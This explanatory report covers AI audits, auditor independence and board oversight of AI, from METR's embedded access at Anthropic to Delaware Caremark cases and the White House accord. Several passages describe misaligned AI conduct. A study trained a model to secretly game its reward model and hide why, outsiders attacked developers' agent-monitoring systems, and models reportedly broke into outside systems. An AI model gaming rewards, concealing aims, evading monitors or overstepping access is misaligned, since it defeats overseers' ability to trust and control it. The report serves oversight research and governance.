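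The estimated fees are small for a frontier developer. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of the twelve developers whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored would cost about $12 million. METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Audits are probably limited more by the number of people who can do the work than by money. The fee matters much more to a deployer, especially one that uses models from several suppliers, so it makes sense for each supplier to commission one audit that all its customers can rely on.

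### What auditors need to see

An Anthropic-led experiment from 2025 shows that access affects what auditors find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and asked teams who did not know the aim to investigate the model.

The aim was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, even when that made the answers worse for users. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these quirks and to avoid revealing why. The finished model put chocolate into recipes where it did not belong.

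Four teams had up to three days to work out what was wrong:

| Teams | What they could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's weights and its training data | All three found the hidden aim |
| One team | Queries to the model only | Did not find it |

The three successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data, tests of the model's behaviour and tools that read its internal activity. The experiment involved only one model and four teams. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered more. The researchers had planted the aim partly through documents in the training data, which auditors could then find. If a model acquired an aim by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

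The result still matters to deployers, because an insurer that reaches its supplier's model over the internet has the same access as the team that failed. The insurer can learn a lot about how the agent handles claims, but it is unlikely to discover an aim that the model has learned to hide.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued for giving auditors wider access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal activity and retrain the model, which makes it easier to find effective attacks and trace their causes. The paper also argued for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documents and internal test results. The 2025 experiment fits this argument, particularly for training data.

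Access has also let outsiders find new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. In two exercises listed in METR's *Updates*, outsiders spent three weeks attacking these systems. A METR employee tested Anthropic's in March 2026, and colleagues from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's in October. Nobody could have found these vulnerabilities from published documents.

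But an auditor can have excellent access and still produce weak evidence, a point that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) summarises some reasons that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, gave at a conference in October. Reviewers need expertise that suits the system, and their results are hard to compare if each uses a different method. Someone who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

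Deep access also creates a security risk, because a thief can attack the auditor instead of the developer. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes neither attack exposed anything sensitive, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. Clean rooms reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues also want them to protect the auditor, by preventing the company from seeing test questions that it might use in training.

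### What makes an auditor independent

An auditor with full access is of little use if it has reasons to soften its findings. Independence depends on who pays the auditor, who chooses it, who can end its access, who decides what it may publish, and how close its staff are to the people they examine. An auditor can be independent in some of these respects but not in others.

The most familiar threat to auditors' independence is that the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, and a harsh audit would have put both sums at risk. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect auditors.

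Brundage and colleagues want similar rules for AI. An auditor's fee should not depend on its findings, lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between a developer and an auditor should wait before working on matters involving their former employer. They also want AI to have its own "auditor of auditors". They acknowledge that a fixed fee is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable report.

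Some rules from accounting would be hard to apply. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for five frontier developers and charged them equal fees would get 20% of its fees from each. Many AI experts also own shares in their former employers. Excluding all of these experts could leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks led by someone else.

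The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes close links between the forum's members, the AI industry and charities in the effective altruism movement. That movement encourages people to do the most good they can and has funded much work on AI safety. The chief executive of one forum member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

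According to a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot account for an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and it allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The gaps Bak-Coleman identifies show what the standard permits, but they aren't evidence that any evaluator has softened a report. Still, outsiders would struggle to detect a softened report when most of the evidence is confidential. The standard should therefore cover at least job offers and recent employment, which are easy to disclose.

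Evaluators may also be biased towards alarming findings. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, and a donor who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe may prefer such findings. A board cannot assume that this pressure cancels out the pressure from developers, who control access and may prefer reassuring results. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the field's independence, and weak methods leave more room for either bias.

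Government testers avoid some of these problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute do not depend on developers' fees. Brundage and colleagues credit the two bodies' tests with finding faults that developers fixed before release. But both have relied largely on developers' voluntary cooperation, and both answer to politicians. In 2025 the US administration dropped the word "safety" from the American centre's name and gave it a mission with more emphasis on competitiveness. The British institute also helps fund METR, so when the two agree, their findings are not fully independent.

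### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic is testing a closer arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It and other developers had pledged in the White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

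Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison holds for access but not for much else:

| | METR at Anthropic | Resident examiner at a US national bank | Auditor of a US listed company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors, though AI companies give it free use of their models | The regulator, from fees it charges banks | The company |
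| Who chooses | Anthropic | The regulator | The board's audit committee |
| Who can end access | Anthropic, according to Gyges | The regulator | The company, which must disclose the change |
| Who may publish | METR, after any redactions Anthropic requires | Findings about a bank are normally confidential | The auditor's opinion appears with the accounts |
| Personal ties | METR has a conflict of interest policy and discloses ties it cannot remove | Some senior examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they examined | Rules cover family and jobs, and lead partners rotate after five years |

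METR is largely independent of AI developers financially. It reports on its website that it has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. It does use significant amounts of free computing on these developers' models. A developer that withdrew this help would make METR's research more expensive but could not put METR out of business.

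The terms on publication are also fairly strong. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of these categories. According to InternetUA, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

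METR used this freedom in November, when it disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold. However, deeper access can limit what auditors can publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. METR had much greater access for its October assessment at Anthropic, but it could not publish most of its best evidence. Outsiders therefore got a better-informed judgement that they were less able to check. Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence partly because otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

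The arrangement is weakest on how the auditor is chosen, how the arrangement can be ended, and the auditor's social ties. In September, a month before Anthropic published the terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to step aside.

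The objection about staffing can be checked against METR's size. Its website lists 27 technical staff besides its leadership. If each of the four companies in the spring pilot took six of them, three would be left for all other work, including the tests and research its reputation depends on. METR can hire with its new money, but many of the most likely recruits already work for the developers, and hiring them would add to its social ties to those companies.

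The most serious objection is that METR lacks authority. A bank cannot ask its examiner to leave, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Publishing gives it some power, since Anthropic would look bad if it ended the arrangement after a critical report. But the threat of bad publicity is weakest when it matters most, because a company with something serious to hide might accept the embarrassment.

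*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The approach is already better than a short test on confidential terms, and METR's published disagreement is evidence of that. But it depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A government that paid the evaluators and guaranteed their access would remove much of the problem.

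In the meantime, Anthropic's directors could do part of this themselves by requiring board approval and a public explanation for any decision to end METR's access, much as a listed company must disclose a change of auditors.

### Certificates that suppliers show their customers

Few deployers will send an auditor into a frontier developer. Instead, their supplier gives them documents, most often a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 (the standard for managing AI) or a SOC 2 report (which follows criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants).

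A certification body issues an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate after checking that the company manages AI as the standard requires. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year. It covers only the products and offices named in its scope, so a large supplier can hold a valid certificate that doesn't cover the service a customer buys. A customer should ask for the scope and for the "statement of applicability", which records the controls the supplier has chosen.

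SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant, not a certificate. It always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures.

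Suppose the insurer's supplier has both documents. They answer some of the board's questions about the claims agent but not others:

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the supplier have a process for managing AI risks? | Yes, within the stated scope | Only as far as its security and other chosen criteria require |
| Did its security controls work all year? | Little detail | Yes, for the period covered, with failures listed |
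| Did it change the model after the insurer's tests? | No | It may show that staff followed the procedure for changes, but not how a change affected the agent |
| Can a fraudster talk the agent past the payment limit? | No | No |

Readers of a SOC 2 report can easily overlook that the supplier may have left out its subcontractors, including the company whose computers run the model. They can also overlook the list of controls that customers must operate themselves. If the supplier relies on an insurer to cancel the accounts of departing staff, and the insurer does not, a former employee can still log in despite a clean report.

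These documents are still worth having, because they save each customer from repeating the same checks, and a supplier that cannot produce them may have neglected basic security. But neither involves testing the model for dangerous behaviour. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

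New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the audit requirement, though it may be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

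For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had investigators check 391 employers' websites for these summaries. They found 18 audits (4.6%) and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no posted audit uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

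In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the system. They found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, software vendors and auditors had largely settled these matters among themselves. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed.

New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Job applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

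A company can avoid the same weaknesses in audits it commissions itself. Its board can decide which systems an auditor must cover, instead of leaving that choice to the departments that use them. The board can also set in advance the result that would make the company stop using a system.

### What Europe and California require

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for the most serious risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough and is at least as safe as that model. It can also skip them if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but must then account for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. After release, the developer should give a suitable number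 of outside evaluators free access to the model for research.

The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its requirement covers tests of models, which are much narrower than an audit of the company. The developer also normally chooses the evaluator. Excusing developers who search for an evaluator and can't find one is understandable while so few people can do the work. But regulators will have to check that developers offered reasonable terms, because an evaluator who refuses a restrictive contract can look much like one who was never available.

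California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is less demanding. The largest developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must report how far outside evaluators were involved when they release a new frontier model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. A deployer's board can still use these disclosures to compare suppliers before signing a contract.

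## The board's legal duties, committees and sources of information

Outside evaluators can publish their findings, but only a company's board can order its executives to act on them, and only if the board hears about them. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of two-thirds of the Fortune 500, have spent 30 years working out how hard directors must try to learn about problems in their companies. The standard they have set is low. None of the leading cases concerns AI, but they are useful to directors because they describe how boards stayed unaware of dangers that people lower in the company knew about.

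### The duty to have a reporting system

In 1995 Caremark, a healthcare company, agreed to pay about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, approved a settlement in 1996 that cost the directors nothing, but its opinion defined what is now called the Caremark duty. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system to inform them about legal compliance and other central risks. They also breach it if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

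Both kinds of breach require bad faith, so even gross carelessness is not enough. Shareholders also have to sue on the company's behalf, and must first show why the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to bring the case, usually before they can question anyone under oath. Most claims fail at that stage, and the Caremark opinion called this kind of claim possibly the hardest in company law for a plaintiff to win.

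The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the claim more credible. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 an outbreak of listeria from its plants killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off a third of its workers. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the board allegedly had no committee for food safety, no regular process for discussing it, and no rule about which safety reports directors should see. Managers reported on operations in general and decided whether to mention food safety, according to JD Supra. They knew of serious problems but did not report them to the board.

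Blue Bell's directors argued that government inspectors already visited the plants. The court replied that complying with regulations did not mean that the board was monitoring food safety. A board that relies on its AI supplier's certificate is in a similar position.

Boeing's board had a similar gap. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a claim against the directors proceed. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that nothing required managers to report on it. Staff had raised concerns internally, but these never reached the directors. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

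The shareholders alleged that executives at both companies decided what safety news the directors heard. They also said neither board had its own way to get safety information, such as a committee with a fixed agenda, a required report or a route for staff complaints. Neither case had gone to trial, so the courts were judging allegations.

The Blue Bell case finally went to trial in February 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) describes it as the first trial to test the limits of Caremark claims. The company's vice president of operations testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sold the ice cream (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026)). That chief executive, Paul Kruse, instead described regular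 reviews of inspection reports, monthly board meetings with detailed minutes and an "open door" (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026)). An open door does little to help directors who do not know what to ask about. After the trial ended in March, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described a win for the directors as very probable.

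### Officers and the duty to pass warnings on

In 2023 the Court of Chancery ruled that officers, the senior executives who run a company, owe this duty too. Shareholders had accused a former head of human resources at McDonald's of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself. A chief executive's duty covers the whole company, while other officers' duties usually cover only their own departments. Officers' duties include reporting serious warnings to the chief executive or the board. The court later dismissed the McDonald's case because the board had tried to improve the company's culture, as Bloomberg Government notes.

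The ruling matters for AI because directors are rarely the first to learn of a problem. If the insurer's head of claims found evidence that the agent was breaking the law and kept it from the board, that executive could face personal liability.

### Claims that survived and claims that failed

Several oversight claims survived early dismissal in the two years after *Marchand*. Since 2023 the court has dismissed claims against several companies' directors and let others proceed, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). Recent decisions have gone both ways:

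| Company and date | What shareholders or creditors alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regions Bank, 2025 | Directors took a year and a half to end illegal practices while they planned how to replace the revenue | Proceeded |
| Teligent, a drug company, September 2025 | No system to oversee compliance with drug regulations | Mostly proceeded |
| eXp, an estate agency group, January 2026 | Directors and officers did not respond to clear warnings of sexual misconduct | Proceeded |
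| B. Riley, a financial company, 2026 | Directors failed to detect an outside party's misconduct | Rejected |
| Boeing, August 2026 | Directors ignored years of reports about manufacturing faults | Dismissed |

A claim that proceeds is still far from a judgment, but settling it can be expensive. Bloomberg Government reports settlements of $111 million at the drug distributor Cencora and $190 million at Meta.

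Teligent allegedly had no reporting system, even for a risk central to its business (Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). The claim against the chief executive and another officer also survived the motion to dismiss. Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al* points out that the better plaintiffs show that no reporting system existed, the harder it is for them to show that warnings reached the board. The eXp claim was instead based on red flags that directors and senior officers allegedly saw but failed to address in good faith (Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026)).

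The second Boeing case is the most instructive for a board that wants good evidence. After the crashes, Boeing's directors set up an aerospace safety committee (Wachtell Lipton, 2026). Its members were independent and many had engineering or safety expertise, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Then, in January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet, and eight people had minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put the bolts back or recorded removing them.

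Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, describe how shareholders drew 95 pages of allegations largely from the board's safety reports. The judge, Morgan Zurn, had let the 2021 claim proceed but dismissed this one. Zurn held that regular reports of problems can show that a reporting system is working, and that how directors respond to them is normally a business decision. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, stress that detailed board records help defeat such claims. Their firm represented Boeing and the directors, but the outcome supports their point about records.

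Directors sometimes worry that asking for bad news will create evidence against them. The Boeing ruling gives them much less reason to worry, but it also shows that a board can be legally protected while safety problems persist. Reports in 2022 and 2023 had told the board that factory staff were still breaking the rules for recording finished work and replaced parts. Managers were working on the problem without much improvement. The court saw no need for the board to act on those reports, but a director concerned about the safety of the aircraft could reasonably have asked why years of effort had achieved so little.

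### Whether AI safety falls under the duty

The argument that directors owe this duty for AI safety holds only if AI safety is central to the company, a failure involves a breach of law or a clear warning of disaster, and the directors acted in bad faith.

Frontier developers easily meet the first condition if they sell little besides AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After such a warning, its directors could hardly argue that safety is a side issue. The argument is a little weaker for Google and Meta, which have large businesses besides AI models, although a serious enough accident could still threaten either company. For companies that deploy AI, the answer depends on how they use it. At an insurer, a system that pays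 claims is central to the business, but one that helps staff draft memos is not.

It is less clear whether an AI failure involves breaking the law. The insurer's $5,000 approval limit is its own rule, so a Delaware court would probably treat 40 unapproved payments as a business problem. If the agent wrongly refused valid claims, the insurer might be breaking state laws on claims handling, and the board would have a compliance risk to oversee. Legislators have begun to make frontier developers' promises legally binding. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own safety framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer's board therefore needs to know whether the company follows its framework, if only to oversee legal compliance.

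The B. Riley decision limits what the boards of companies that deploy AI must oversee. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) summarises it as holding that the duty of oversight covers a company's own compliance and not other people's misconduct, even when that misconduct could cost the company a great deal. By that reasoning, the insurer's directors would probably not be liable for missing a fault that their supplier had hidden, but they would still have to oversee whether the insurer obeyed the law when using the supplier's model.

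Bad faith is the hardest part of a claim to prove. A board that sets up a committee, reads its reports and lets managers work on the faults has probably met its duty, even if the faults persist. A claim would be much stronger against a board that had no reporting on AI at all, or one that knew a system was breaking the law and kept it running for the revenue. The Regions Bank claim survived largely because the directors had allegedly known about illegal conduct and let it continue for the revenue. The court in that case also treated a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag, and accepted that several weak warnings could together amount to one.

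The argument is therefore plausible for the most serious failures at companies that depend on AI, but it does not make ordinary AI risk management a legal duty. Directors can meet their legal duty with a sincere attempt that doesn't work, so compliance is poor evidence that their AI systems are safe.

English law sets a stricter standard. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same role, so a careless director can be in breach without bad faith. After the trader Nick Leeson's hidden losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995, a court disqualified several of its former directors from running companies. It held that directors may delegate work but must understand the business well enough to supervise that work. A director who approves an AI agent without understanding what it is allowed to do could face the same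 criticism. But shareholders need a court's permission to sue on a company's behalf, and such lawsuits are rare.

Under Texas statutes, by contrast, courts presume that directors act in good faith, and a plaintiff must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law to hold them liable. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is incorporated in Texas.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for much of what courts found missing at Blue Bell and Boeing. Six executives signed it on 29 September 2026: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. Microsoft and Amazon, which also publish safety frameworks, did not sign.

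The accord describes four layers of control but originally set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Layer | What the accord asks for | What the companies agreed in December | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, and prevent unintended hacking | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Each company's standards are internal, so they may differ |
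| Internal checking team | Check that the controls work and that faults are fixed | Form the team by 31 December | Whether the team will be separate from the people it checks |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December | When the auditor must finish |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and ensure that faults are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether the meeting happens, since it is only an aim |

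The December commitments describe the internal team's job as monitoring model safety, but under the accord the team was supposed to check that monitoring. A team that did both would be checking its own work. Under the timetable, an auditor hired on 31 December will have had one month before the committee's target date, so the first meeting will probably have to rely mostly on what management says.

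The accord remains voluntary. Mascellino reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance also favoured working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, a presidential adviser on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Supporters can fairly point out that companies can create a committee in weeks, while a law may take years and could lock in a poor standard.

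Amodei called the accord only "a start". Basu describes it as industry self-regulation in response to an alarming series of safety failures. The text leaves open the possibility that its measures could later become law. For now, a signatory that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no penalty, unless it has also misled investors or broken some other law.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories had already adopted several of the accord's practices. The accord's board committee is probably the largest change. When Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks in December 2025, four of the six signatories (Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI) received 10% or less for board-level risk committees. Those companies may have committees that their frameworks do not mention.

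### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% for board risk committees, and Anthropic scored 25%. Naver's framework gives its board or risk committee the final decision, but Naver scored only 10% for how risk reports reach senior management and the board, so a committee with the power to act might not learn when it needs to.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, reverse management's decisions and require a different course of action. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained terms confirming that the committee could halt a model's release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI but not on the company's board. Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether the committee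 had ever stopped or delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

Anthropic has taken a different approach with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company:

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Directors of the controlling foundation | Trustees outside the board |
| Power over a release | Can halt it | No direct power, but can elect directors, eventually a majority |
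| Information | Reports that it requires from management | Under the May 2025 policy, reports on models' abilities and safeguards |
| Main weakness | It has to know what to ask for | Replacing directors is slow, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers |

The committee is better suited to stopping a dangerous launch at short notice, but the Trust may have more influence over several years because it elects directors who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an oversight body outside the board, and ten of the twelve companies scored zero. However, the Trust is not a committee of the board, so it does not by itself meet the accord's fourth requirement.

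Both bodies depend heavily on management for information. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A committee that saw only the leaders' decision might never learn that they had not consulted the group. The committee could prevent this by requiring the group to send its recommendations to the directors and executives at the same time.

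### What OpenAI's board heard before November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

One of them, Helen Toner, gave a fuller account in May 2024. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey describes two other incidents. Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, but the records Toner requested showed approval for only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The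 directors learned of the test when an employee told one of them in a corridor, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

OpenAI's new leadership denied that safety was the reason for Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for the company. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but that the board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events.

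OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the former directors' accounts. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, Toner in defending the decision and the company in defending its chief executive. Their statements are also partly compatible, because a board can lose trust in what it is told about safety without believing that any product is dangerous. The two incidents in Hagey's account are the most useful to other boards. In one, a director found an error by asking for the underlying record. In the other, the board learned of a lapse only because an employee happened to meet a director.

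In March 2024 OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline and further board committees. A reporting channel can still fail if executives dismiss the warnings sent through it. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models broke into outside systems in 2026. The safety committee's power to halt work is useful only if such warnings reach the committee before executives have dealt with them.

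### Whistleblowers and state law

Companies can also discourage staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Anthropic's May 2025 policy promised not to use such agreements in ways that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer's own conduct could go to a director. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 at 90% for this kind of reporting channel, and Microsoft and xAI at 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise protection from retaliation.

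California has since put part of this into law with SB 53, which prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the public. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give each person who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director it accuses. For frontier AI, this comes close to requiring the channel that Boeing's board lacked.

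The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not be protected. The channel is for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law, not safety concerns in general.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it might not have qualified on that ground. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the federal task force has also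 told AI companies to report incidents.

These deadlines are much shorter than the usual gap between board meetings. A company that has to notify a state within three days needs a way to tell its directors just as quickly, or they may learn of an incident from the regulator. Directors should also set a lower threshold for reports to the board than the law sets for reports to the state, because a near miss can often alert a company to a problem before it harms anyone.

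### Executives who certify the controls

US law has stronger rules for financial accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify that, as far as they know, each annual and quarterly report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the controls behind it. They must also certify that they have told the external auditor and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in financial controls and any fraud involving managers. Executives who knowingly sign a false certification can go to prison. The audit committee must also maintain a channel for anonymous complaints about accounting.

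Much of the benefit comes before anyone signs, because a chief executive who could go to prison has good reason to ask each department head for a similar signed statement, and they then have reason to check first. Neither SB 53 nor the White House accord requires an equivalent personal certificate for AI safety, but a board can ask for one. The insurer's head of claims might certify every quarter that each payment above $5,000 was approved beforehand, and list any exceptions. A careful executive would want to compare the payment log with the bank's list before signing.

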